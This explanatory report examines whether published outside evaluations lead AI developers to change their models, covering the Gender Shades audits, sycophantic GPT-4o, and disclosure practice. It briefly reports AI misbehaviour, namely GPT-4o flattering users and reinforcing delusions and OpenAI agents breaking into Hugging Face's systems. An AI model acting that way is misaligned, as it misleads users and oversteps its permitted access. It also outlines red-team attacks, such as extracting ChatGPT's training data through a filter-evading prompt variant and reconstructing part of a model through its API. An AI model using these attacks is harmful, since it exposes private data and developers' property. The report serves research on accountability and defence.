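# Published outside evaluations of AI models and whether developers change the models in response

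## What outside evaluations are, and how to tell whether one changed a model

An outside evaluation, which specialists usually call a third-party evaluation, is a test of an AI model's behaviour that people outside the developer design and run. The developer is the company that trains the model or runs the product built on it. Testers might show a face-recognition program a thousand photographs and count its mistakes. Or they might ask a chatbot several hundred risky questions and calculate its harmful response rate, the share of answers they judge harmful by their own stated criteria. They then publish the results, often hoping that the developer will fix the problems they found.

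Developers also test their own models and report the results in documents called system cards or model cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also wants to launch it. Outside evaluators have no launch date to meet, but they can't order a fix, so a published test improves a model only if the developer chooses to act or someone makes it act. Whether a test led to a change is harder to establish than the original fault, since developers revise their products all the time and for many reasons.

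### Who the testers are and what they can reach

Academics, campaign groups and journalists generally choose what to test themselves, while contracted evaluators test by agreement with the developer, sometimes before the model is released to the public. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 alongside work from outside universities, and found that academics mostly take measurements. Only 14% of the abstracts of studies that tested a product, model or algorithm used the word "accountability", and few of the studies made demands. Campaign groups combine their tests with lawsuits and lobbying. Journalists often start from a reader's tip and gather their own data by scraping websites or asking users to donate records. Birhane and colleagues class anyone with a contract as an "internal" auditor, even an outside firm, because the company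 being tested typically selects and pays them.

Most testers use access that anyone can get, either typing into the public product or sending questions automatically through the programming interface (API) that developers sell to other software makers. A few contracted evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, have tested unreleased models. According to Brundage and colleagues, this early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch, and evaluators almost never saw training data or the model's internal workings.

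Outside investigators' access can be limited even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

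How much an evaluator's access to a model matters depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. For estimating how unequally a program treats two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than a look inside the model. For catching a developer that passes off false answers as the model's own, access was decisive. Counting a chatbot's harmful answers seems closer to the first task, and a patient outsider can do it with an ordinary account. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that safety guardrails in a released product can hide what a model is capable of. This is a serious obstacle to measuring dangerous abilities, but an evaluator who wants to know what a teenager will see needs the guardrails left on.

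Testing a model through its API can give different results from testing the public product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that most evaluations of medical advice use the API because copying answers out of a chat window by hand, though closer to what users do, is slow. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between two successive versions of the model.

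Contracts also hinder outside evaluations. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine developers had terms of service that either restricted benchmarking or banned competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

### What a developer can change

Fixes differ in how deep they go and how long they take. The times below are rough, especially for filters and features, because developers rarely publish when they began work.

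| Change | What it alters | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | The model's surroundings | Hours to days |
| Filter or classifier: separate software that screens questions or answers | The model's surroundings | Days to weeks |
| Product feature: age checks, parental controls, links to a helpline | The model's surroundings | Weeks to months |
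| Rollback: withdrawal of a released version in favour of an earlier one | The model that users reach | About a day or two |
| Retraining | The model itself, through its weights (the numbers that training sets) | Weeks to months |
| Written policy | Neither | As long as approval takes |
| Published documentation, such as a system card | Neither | As long as approval takes |

OpenAI's response to an excessively flattering model is a well-documented example of the faster changes in the table. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users too much. The first fix, a change to the system prompt, went out overnight, according to an OpenAI employee quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April, three days after the release, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By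 the next day every free user had the earlier version, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Retraining takes longer. By OpenAI's count, which Willison (2025) relays in a later post, ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier.

It may not matter to a user whether a better answer comes from new weights or from a filter. Both are shipped changes, meaning that they reach users. But a filter on a developer's own chatbot doesn't affect people who use the same model through another company's app, whereas retraining affects every app that uses the retrained model. Developers commonly combine the two. Anthropic says it handles conversations about suicide and self-harm partly through Claude's system prompt and partly through reinforcement learning,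 a form of training that rewards the model for appropriate answers.

A new policy or a fuller system card does not by itself change a model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer among the nine that ties its content policy to a particular version of a model. Policies can also lag well behind events. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that they updated their rules for reporting flaws after academic papers and real incidents had raised the problems.

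### How publication could press a company

The most obvious route is through users, who can complain or leave. They probably have little leverage when the person harmed is not the one who pays. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures drawn mainly from news reports. It found tentative signs that organisations that suffer harm get more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users get something more like a blog post.

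Business customers buy in bulk and have their own reputations to protect. Few can test a model thoroughly themselves, so Brundage and colleagues expect them to rely on shared independent assessments when choosing a supplier. Investors may see the same findings as a warning of future costs. Insurers have a similar interest, and some already exclude AI-related harms from their cover. Inside the company that developed the model, a public finding can help staff who had raised the problem but failed to persuade their colleagues. This effect is the hardest to observe because such disagreements usually stay private.

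Regulators and courts can compel companies to make changes. Birhane and colleagues credit investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup with directly inspiring official action, including a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts. A published test may also help show in court that a company knew of a danger before someone was harmed.

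The routes overlap, which makes it hard to tell which one led to a change. HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product. It later announced that it would stop using facial analysis, but by then a campaign group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Crediting the audit with that decision would require ruling out the complaint as the cause.

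### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a publication changed a model rest on evidence of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. The company replied.
2. The company announced a change.
3. A retest confirmed the change.
4. A comparison group, or the company's own account, ties the change to the publication.

Few AI incidents have even a recorded official response. The AI Incident Database began tagging these responses in 2023, and Richards and colleagues report that 5.8% of new incidents since then have one. The tags depend on what volunteers submit, so the true share is presumably higher. A response can also be a denial. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, sorted the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents into categories, including one for avoidance and denial.

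An announcement commits the company to something, but Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a reported commitment doesn't establish that the company kept it or that it worked. Some promises are too vague for an outsider to check. For example, after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed "refining core training techniques" among its next steps.

A retest repeats the earlier test closely enough to show whether the model's behaviour changed. It uses the same prompts, scoring and means of access, with several runs because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, some in the chat window and some through the API. Graders scored each reply for behaviour such as flattery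 and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat window. A tester who used the API for the first test and the chat window for the retest would therefore have measured a drop of nearly half, even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

Conversely, a product can change while its name stays the same. In a test of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, bad behaviour outweighed good by roughly ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the relevant prompts in October, under the same model name, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. A retest can therefore show that behaviour changed, but often can't show which part of the system changed or when.

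A retest also doesn't show why a model changed. Sometimes the company gives the reason. If it says an outside report prompted a fix, that is good evidence, especially if it gains nothing by saying so. But to look responsive, a company may credit a report for a change it had already planned, or it may present a change made under pressure as part of its own plans. When the company's account is missing or self-serving, telling whether the evaluation caused the change requires a comparison.

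### Why timing proves little

Suppose testers give 200 risky prompts to each of two chatbots in January and publish a report that names only one of the developers, Company A. In July they repeat the test. (The companies and numbers are invented.)

| | January | July | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, named | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Company B, not named | 58% | 38% | 20 points |

A's harmful response rate fell by 25 percentage points after the embarrassing public report. B's fell by 20 points without such a report, perhaps because both companies had adopted a better training method. The report might therefore explain only the 5-point difference. With 200 prompts per test, the standard error of that difference (a measure of how far chance alone might move it) is about 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

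Company B is the comparison group, used to estimate what would have happened to A without the report. The better training method is a confounder, another event that could explain the change. The subtraction removes its effect because the method reached both companies. A lawsuit against A alone in March would also be a confounder, but the subtraction would not remove its effect. Behaviours that the report did not mention can also serve as a comparison group, if testers measured them both times.

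The method assumes that A and B would otherwise have changed in the same way. Good studies state this assumption openly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model for securing their software. The paper compares disclosures of software flaws across groups of firms, and assumes that the proportional difference between the groups would have stayed constant without the project. It also notes that this assumption could fail if China had tightened its disclosure rules after the launch, because Chinese firms' disclosures would then have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

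Published tests in particular have two further problems. Company B can read the report about A and quietly fix its own product, which makes the comparison understate the effect. Testers also tend to name the worst performer, whose low score may have been partly bad luck and would have improved somewhat on a second test even if the company had changed nothing.

Causes are usually harder to identify in real cases than in the invented one. In the chat window, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much bad behaviour from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. The improvement came with a new generation of model, after months of alarming news stories and several lawsuits. They take it as a sign that company choices can influence such behaviour, which seems right. But the timing doesn't show whether the improvement came from the news coverage, the lawsuits or ordinary product development.

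Selection also distorts the record, because successes get reported, while an investigation that changed nothing leaves little for a reviewer to find. Birhane and colleagues found that journalists had the most impact of the groups they examined, but their sample of journalists consisted of two of the most prominent outlets in the field, and the evidence of impact came from the audit reports themselves and from news stories.

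A developer could, however, fix a published fault without telling anyone, and unless someone reran the test, the evaluation would appear to have changed nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial model connections, over more than four months, for shifts in the probabilities behind a single word or word fragment of output. The checks found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in models whose weights anyone can download, where users might expect stability. Two of the hosting companies told the researchers that they could not share details. The technique can detect that something changed but not whether answers became safer. Developers' release notes provide little of this information. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers flagged safety-relevant changes in them.

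## The 2018 audit of facial analysis software and its repeat

Facial analysis software predicts attributes such as gender, age or expression from a photograph, while facial recognition software is meant to match a face to a particular person. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, became interested in how well facial analysis software worked on different people after one program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested the gender predictions of three commercial products in April and May 2017. They published the results in February 2018 as *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018).

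A second audit, in August 2018, retested the same three companies and added two that the first had not named, which serve as a rough comparison group. Few studies of published evaluations have both a retest and a comparison group.

### The first audit

The test sets available in 2017 could barely have revealed poor performance on dark-skinned women. In one, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the subjects were lighter-skinned and only 4.4%, about 22 people, were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

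A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, using only "male" and "female" because the products returned no other labels. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people.

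The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose service is called Face++. Microsoft and IBM had large shares of the market. Including Megvii let the researchers check whether software developed in Asia had different weaknesses. Gebru worked for Microsoft, so the audit of its product wasn't entirely external.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
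|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's and Megvii's software was wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. A buyer who saw only the bottom row might have thought all three products were good enough.

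Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose pictures were consistently good and whose skin types varied widely. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or the lighter-skinned women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Image quality could not account for that difference. The researchers allowed that skin colour itself might not be the whole cause, and that face shape, or styles of hair and dress that were rare in the training data, might have contributed.

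On 19 December 2017, before the results were public, the researchers sent all three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The New York Times reported the findings and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the findings at an academic conference two weeks later.

### The repeat test

On 21 August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' current software. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that the original three companies had all released new versions and that each had become more accurate, most of all for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) expanded this account and added later developments.

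| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Some of the 2018 figures for the named companies were calculated by subtracting the published changes from the 2017 rates. The named companies' error rates across all faces also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so results for darker-skinned women improved without worsening overall accuracy. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66% and Kairos's was 6.60%.

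With about 270 darker-skinned women in the set, chance might shift one of these rates by a few points, but it could not produce falls of 17.7 to 30.4 points. Bad luck in the first test is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers chose the three companies before seeing any scores.

IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. These counts appear to start from the private notice in December, because Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results when the study came out in February. If so, IBM released its version about two weeks after the New York Times story and had probably done much of the work before the story appeared. The private warning and the certainty of publication may have mattered as much to IBM as the publicity.

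The companies' public replies were a poor guide to how much their software improved. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, told the Associated Press that he had answered Buolamwini "pretty much right away" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). IBM was the first to ship a new version, but its software improved the least and still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. Microsoft described its improvements in a product announcement but declined to comment to O'Brien. Megvii seems to have said the least of the three in English, and its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most.

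IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini's retest measured 16.97%. The figures differed because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the audit counted every answer. IBM's method is reasonable for customers who will also discard the less confident answers, but it makes the improvement look larger to everyone else.

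### What the comparison can support

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so we don't know how their error rates had changed by August 2018. This means nobody can calculate the effect of naming companies in the first audit by subtracting the change at these two companies from the change at the named ones.

The average error rate for darker-skinned women at the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. The average for Amazon and Kairos was 26.9% in 2018, but their earlier rates are missing. The table shows how much of the 22.5-point drop would remain after subtracting the change at Amazon and Kairos, under different guesses about their earlier rates.

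| Assumed average for Amazon and Kairos in 2017 | Their fall by 2018 | Extra fall at the named companies |
|---|---|---|
| 26.9% (no change) | 0 points | 22.5 points |
| 34.7% (as bad as IBM) | 7.8 points | 14.7 points |
| 49.4% | 22.5 points | 0 points |

The named companies probably did improve faster than the two unnamed ones. For there to have been no extra fall, the unnamed companies' software would have to have been about as accurate as a coin toss on darker-skinned women in 2017, which is possible but would be surprising in products on sale to the public. This argument rests on plausibility, though, and on two companies that the researchers did not choose at random.

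The repeat audit included Kairos because the company had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon because of news that police were using its software, Rekognition. Kairos's founder had written an article about the problem, so the company knew of the finding even though the first audit had not named it, and it may already have begun repairs. Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less money to spend on new data.

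Amazon was closer in size to the companies named in the first audit. That audit had not named Amazon, but by the retest in August 2018 the company had already been criticized for a related fault. In July the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare all 535 members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, as Gizmodo reported. Amazon's reply, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018), is dated 27 July, less than four weeks before the retest. The ACLU had tested face matching, not gender classification, and Amazon had little time to change its software before the retest.

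IBM and Microsoft, two of the named companies, referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates and attributed the improvement largely to better training data. Such statements can be self-serving, but these concerned the behaviour that the audit had measured, and the retest confirmed that it had changed. The announcements and the gap between named and unnamed companies make it likely that the audit at least led the companies to give the problem higher priority. It is unknown how much of the 22.5 points the audit accounts for.

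Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the earlier performance of Amazon and Kairos is unknown and that "no conclusions can be made" about their rate of improvement. But they also write that the audit was much more effective in reducing disparities at the companies it targeted than at the others, which is more than the data can show. Later retellings omit the caution. According to a lecture slide from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group, services improved at the companies the researchers had contacted but not at those they had not contacted. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) states that the scrutiny led to fairer AI systems.

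It is fairly safe to conclude that the fault was fixable, because Microsoft reduced its error from 20.8% to 1.5% in about half a year, on portraits it had not been given. Whatever Amazon's history, the technology could do better than the company's 31.4% error in August 2018.

The companies could have tuned their software to this one test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but the original paper explained how to assemble the set, and IBM had built a replica. In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested different faces and found only small gaps between groups in gender classification by Microsoft and Amazon, but a gap of 19.10 points at Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. Microsoft's gains evidently extended beyond the parliamentary portraits. Amazon, by then publicly named, performed much more like Microsoft than it had a year earlier, although the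 different photographs prevent an exact comparison. IBM had removed its facial analysis API that September, and Kairos had put its own behind a paywall.

### Amazon's dispute with the researchers

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, responded to the publication of Amazon's results in January 2019 with a long rebuttal, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Its main objection was that the study tested facial analysis, while the controversy over policing concerned facial recognition. The two functions use different technology and training data, so in Amazon's view an error rate for guessing gender doesn't show how often the software will pick out the wrong suspect. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed with Amazon and criticised news coverage for confusing the two functions.

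Amazon was right that gender classification and face matching are different functions, but the study had reported its results as gender classification, which Amazon also sold. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* describes a reply published in April 2019 by 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS. They argued that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other. A study later that year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave this some support. It tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This finding applies to the industry and does not give an error rate for Rekognition.

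AWS also objected that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores the software's answer. IBM's two figures show how much a threshold can matter. AWS advised police to use 99%, but a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told reporters that it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. O'Brien reported that, according to the office, a human made the final decision.

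Amazon also cited its own test, in which it used the latest version of its software to classify the gender of more than 12,000 people, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Its post gave no error rates for any group, and the test sorted people by ethnicity rather than skin type, which varies widely within an ethnic group. Still, the small gap that Raji, Gebru and colleagues found the following October suggests that the software had improved.

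AWS complained that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since it had made significant improvements in November 2018. The update does not undermine a measurement made in August, but Amazon released it about two months before the published results named the company. Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, so the update could have been a response to her warning, the ACLU's test, the example of Amazon's competitors, or none of these. Amazon credited no outsider and described the update as part of its continuous improvement of the product.

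### Police use and the limits of a better score

In their reply to Amazon, the researchers also called on the company to stop selling Rekognition to police and, in a passage quoted by Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*, to question whether police should currently be using its products at all. Buolamwini had long argued that reducing errors would not be enough. Internet Health Report quotes her as writing that accurate and inaccurate uses of the technology can both violate civil liberties. A program that identifies everyone at a protest equally well could be more dangerous to them than one that makes mistakes. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress that May to halt police adoption until Congress had put rules in place.

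An audit that scores companies on one task gives them a reason to improve at that task. Raji and Buolamwini concede that such a narrow test can lead companies to overemphasise technical fixes for the groups, tasks and firms it covers. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could guess gender more accurately without reconsidering who their customers were or checking whether their face-matching software had similar gaps.

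In one attempt at repair, IBM released a database of a million photographs to help researchers study the diversity of human faces. Puri told O'Brien that the company's exchanges with Buolamwini had informed the database. The release created a new problem because the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and their owners had published them under licences that allowed reuse but had not agreed to their inclusion in a facial recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues warned in 2020 that audits of this kind can harm the people they are meant to protect.

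In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law governing it. These decisions came during that month's mass protests for racial equality, more than two years after *Gender Shades*. The protests most likely explain why the three competitors acted almost at once.

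Companies were already under pressure from other sources. Amazon's shareholders and employees had objected to its sales of facial recognition to police, San Francisco had banned city use of the technology in May 2019, and members of Congress had proposed several bills. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* described the researchers' letter as adding to concerns raised by consumers, shareholders, policymakers and civil rights organisations. Microsoft had publicly asked for regulation as early as December 2018.

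The audit contributed to this campaign. Shareholders cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. The sequence of events doesn't show whether the companies would have withdrawn in 2020 without the audit. The October 2019 test had already found only small gender-classification gaps at Microsoft and Amazon, so the companies were not simply reacting to the fault the audit had measured.

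## Telling the developer first and publishing later

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies seven weeks before the New York Times named them. Software security researchers have a more formal version of this practice, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed delay, usually 90 days.

The practice grew out of an argument over two simpler policies, publishing a flaw at once and telling only the maker. Publishing at once gave attackers a working method before users had any protection. A researcher who told only the maker might wait indefinitely for a fix, because a flaw that nobody else knew about did the company little harm.

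A publication date gives the company a reason to hurry, because once a flaw is public, attackers can use it and customers can ask why it hasn't been fixed. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted people who receive the reports. The recipients said plans for publication were critical in deciding which reports to handle first, but only two of the 12 forms have a question about them. Those forms belong to Google and to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws.

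### ChatGPT's leaked training data

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In July 2023 researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, noticed that an odd prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. By the end of the month they had realised that its output included passages copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages for about $200 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). Some of the output contained real email addresses and phone numbers. The best existing tests had suggested that ChatGPT revealed almost none of its training data, so a developer relying on them would probably have missed the problem.

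The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. A 404 Media reporter tried the method for the article *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, and ChatGPT refused the request.

*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes tests of OpenAI's filter at Dropbox, a file-storage company that builds products on OpenAI's models. The account is inconsistent about whether OpenAI added the filter just before or just after publication. Similar prompts still got through on 26 October, 57 days after the private notice, so OpenAI seems to have added the filter late in the 90 days or soon afterwards. In January 2024 Dropbox found that a variant of the blocked prompt still extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4. Dropbox told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter blocked the variant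 too.

The first filter caught the form of prompt that the paper emphasised but missed a closely related one, which is stronger evidence than timing that the filter was a response to the paper. Dropbox had publicly described a related weakness that summer, before anyone had shown that it exposed training data, but its engineers observed no filter until around the time the paper was published.

Neither version of the filter removed the memorised text. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes an exploit, which is a particular method of attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. Blocking one kind of prompt is fairly easy, but it is much harder to prevent a model from memorising text or slipping out of its trained behaviour. The original paper presented one attack on ChatGPT. A later version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*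 (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presented two that could recover training data from commercial models, which suggests that the vulnerability remained after the patch.

### Copying part of a model

Several of the same researchers next found a flaw that could expose the developers' own secrets. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could reconstruct the final layer of some commercial models from information that their APIs gave customers. Reconstructing it cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers extracted only one measure of the model's size, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

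According to the researchers' summary, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) is based on an idea they had in 2020, but they did not realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial products. They notified the affected companies in December. Google and OpenAI both seem to have used all the time they had. Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out on 11 March.

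Google and OpenAI limited how customers could combine two API options in one request. This made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered one of the two options, so its models were not exposed to this attack.

The evidence that disclosure caused these changes is strong. Carlini and colleagues write that both companies acted in response to the attack, and they include employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so their statement is close to the companies' own account. OpenAI gave permission before the researchers extracted anything from its models, and it confirmed their results. In return, the researchers deleted the data and kept the size of the GPT-3.5 models secret. Their connections make the case unusual, because a tester without contacts inside the companies could not count on such cooperation.

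### What happened to 20 ordinary complaints

On 16 September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used the account of an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin to ask ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 answers they judged most harmful, one at a time, through OpenAI's web form, which is open to any member of the public in the European Union.

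According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the girl had received one reply after two weeks. It arrived on 24 September and did not identify the report it answered or address the fault.

OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports and used them without replying. CCDH did not repeat the prompts, so its test shows how the company responds to complaints but not whether the model changed. A user who hears nothing still can't tell whether to wait, complain elsewhere or go to the press.

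OpenAI had extended its filter within five days of Dropbox's report. That comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because Dropbox was a business customer with its own security engineers and reported a technical flaw with an obvious patch. But OpenAI's two reporting channels also differed in design. Longpre and colleagues found that the public form had six to nine required fields and did not provide for public disclosure or coordination with other organisations. The channel for security researchers, hosted by the company Bugcrowd, had four required fields and provided for both.

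### Protecting testers and sharing their reports

Testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's rules, because the terms of service often forbid users to seek such answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that public-interest researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

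They asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue anyone who tested their models in good faith and followed their disclosure rules, which could include keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed time. The second, a technical safe harbour, was to try not to suspend those testers' accounts and to offer an appeal after any suspension. Developers could not be the sole judges of good faith.

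The protection would depend on what people did rather than on whether they claimed to be researchers, and anyone who broke the rules would lose it. It would not prevent criminal prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is illegal whatever the purpose, and only governments can grant an exemption.

OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the limits of the protection remained unclear. The advance notice led OpenAI to change a policy, but not a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* names Cohere as another partial exception among the developers. Cohere allowed stress testing of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

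Testers also need to know where to send a report, and a flaw in one company's model may exist in others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama models. FLARE-AI, which builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, is a working version of such a system. A tester fills in one form with six required fields and can send it to several developers, public databases and security agencies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. It is not yet known whether FLARE-AI will lead to faster fixes.

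In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for finding flaws, launched a legal safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), a company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if others do. Under the terms in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company cannot decide alone what counts as good faith. Adoption is optional and does not oblige a company to accept any new type of report. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside testing. For example, OpenAI selects the members of its own testing network, and Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication.

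### Which flaws developers accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. As of August 2025, 40% paid for such reports and 36% had no public channel for them. Only 18% had policies that mentioned AI-specific problems.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model or part of it | 9 | 1 |
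| Prompt injection: text from an attacker that takes control of the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure answers | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks: prompts that get round a model's safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they fairly clearly show that vendors readily accept problems that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten the vendors' property, and disagree about problems with a chatbot's answers. Some of their reasons for excluding problems are practical. Meta excluded faults that testers could not reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly.

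The newer schemes mostly keep to this division:

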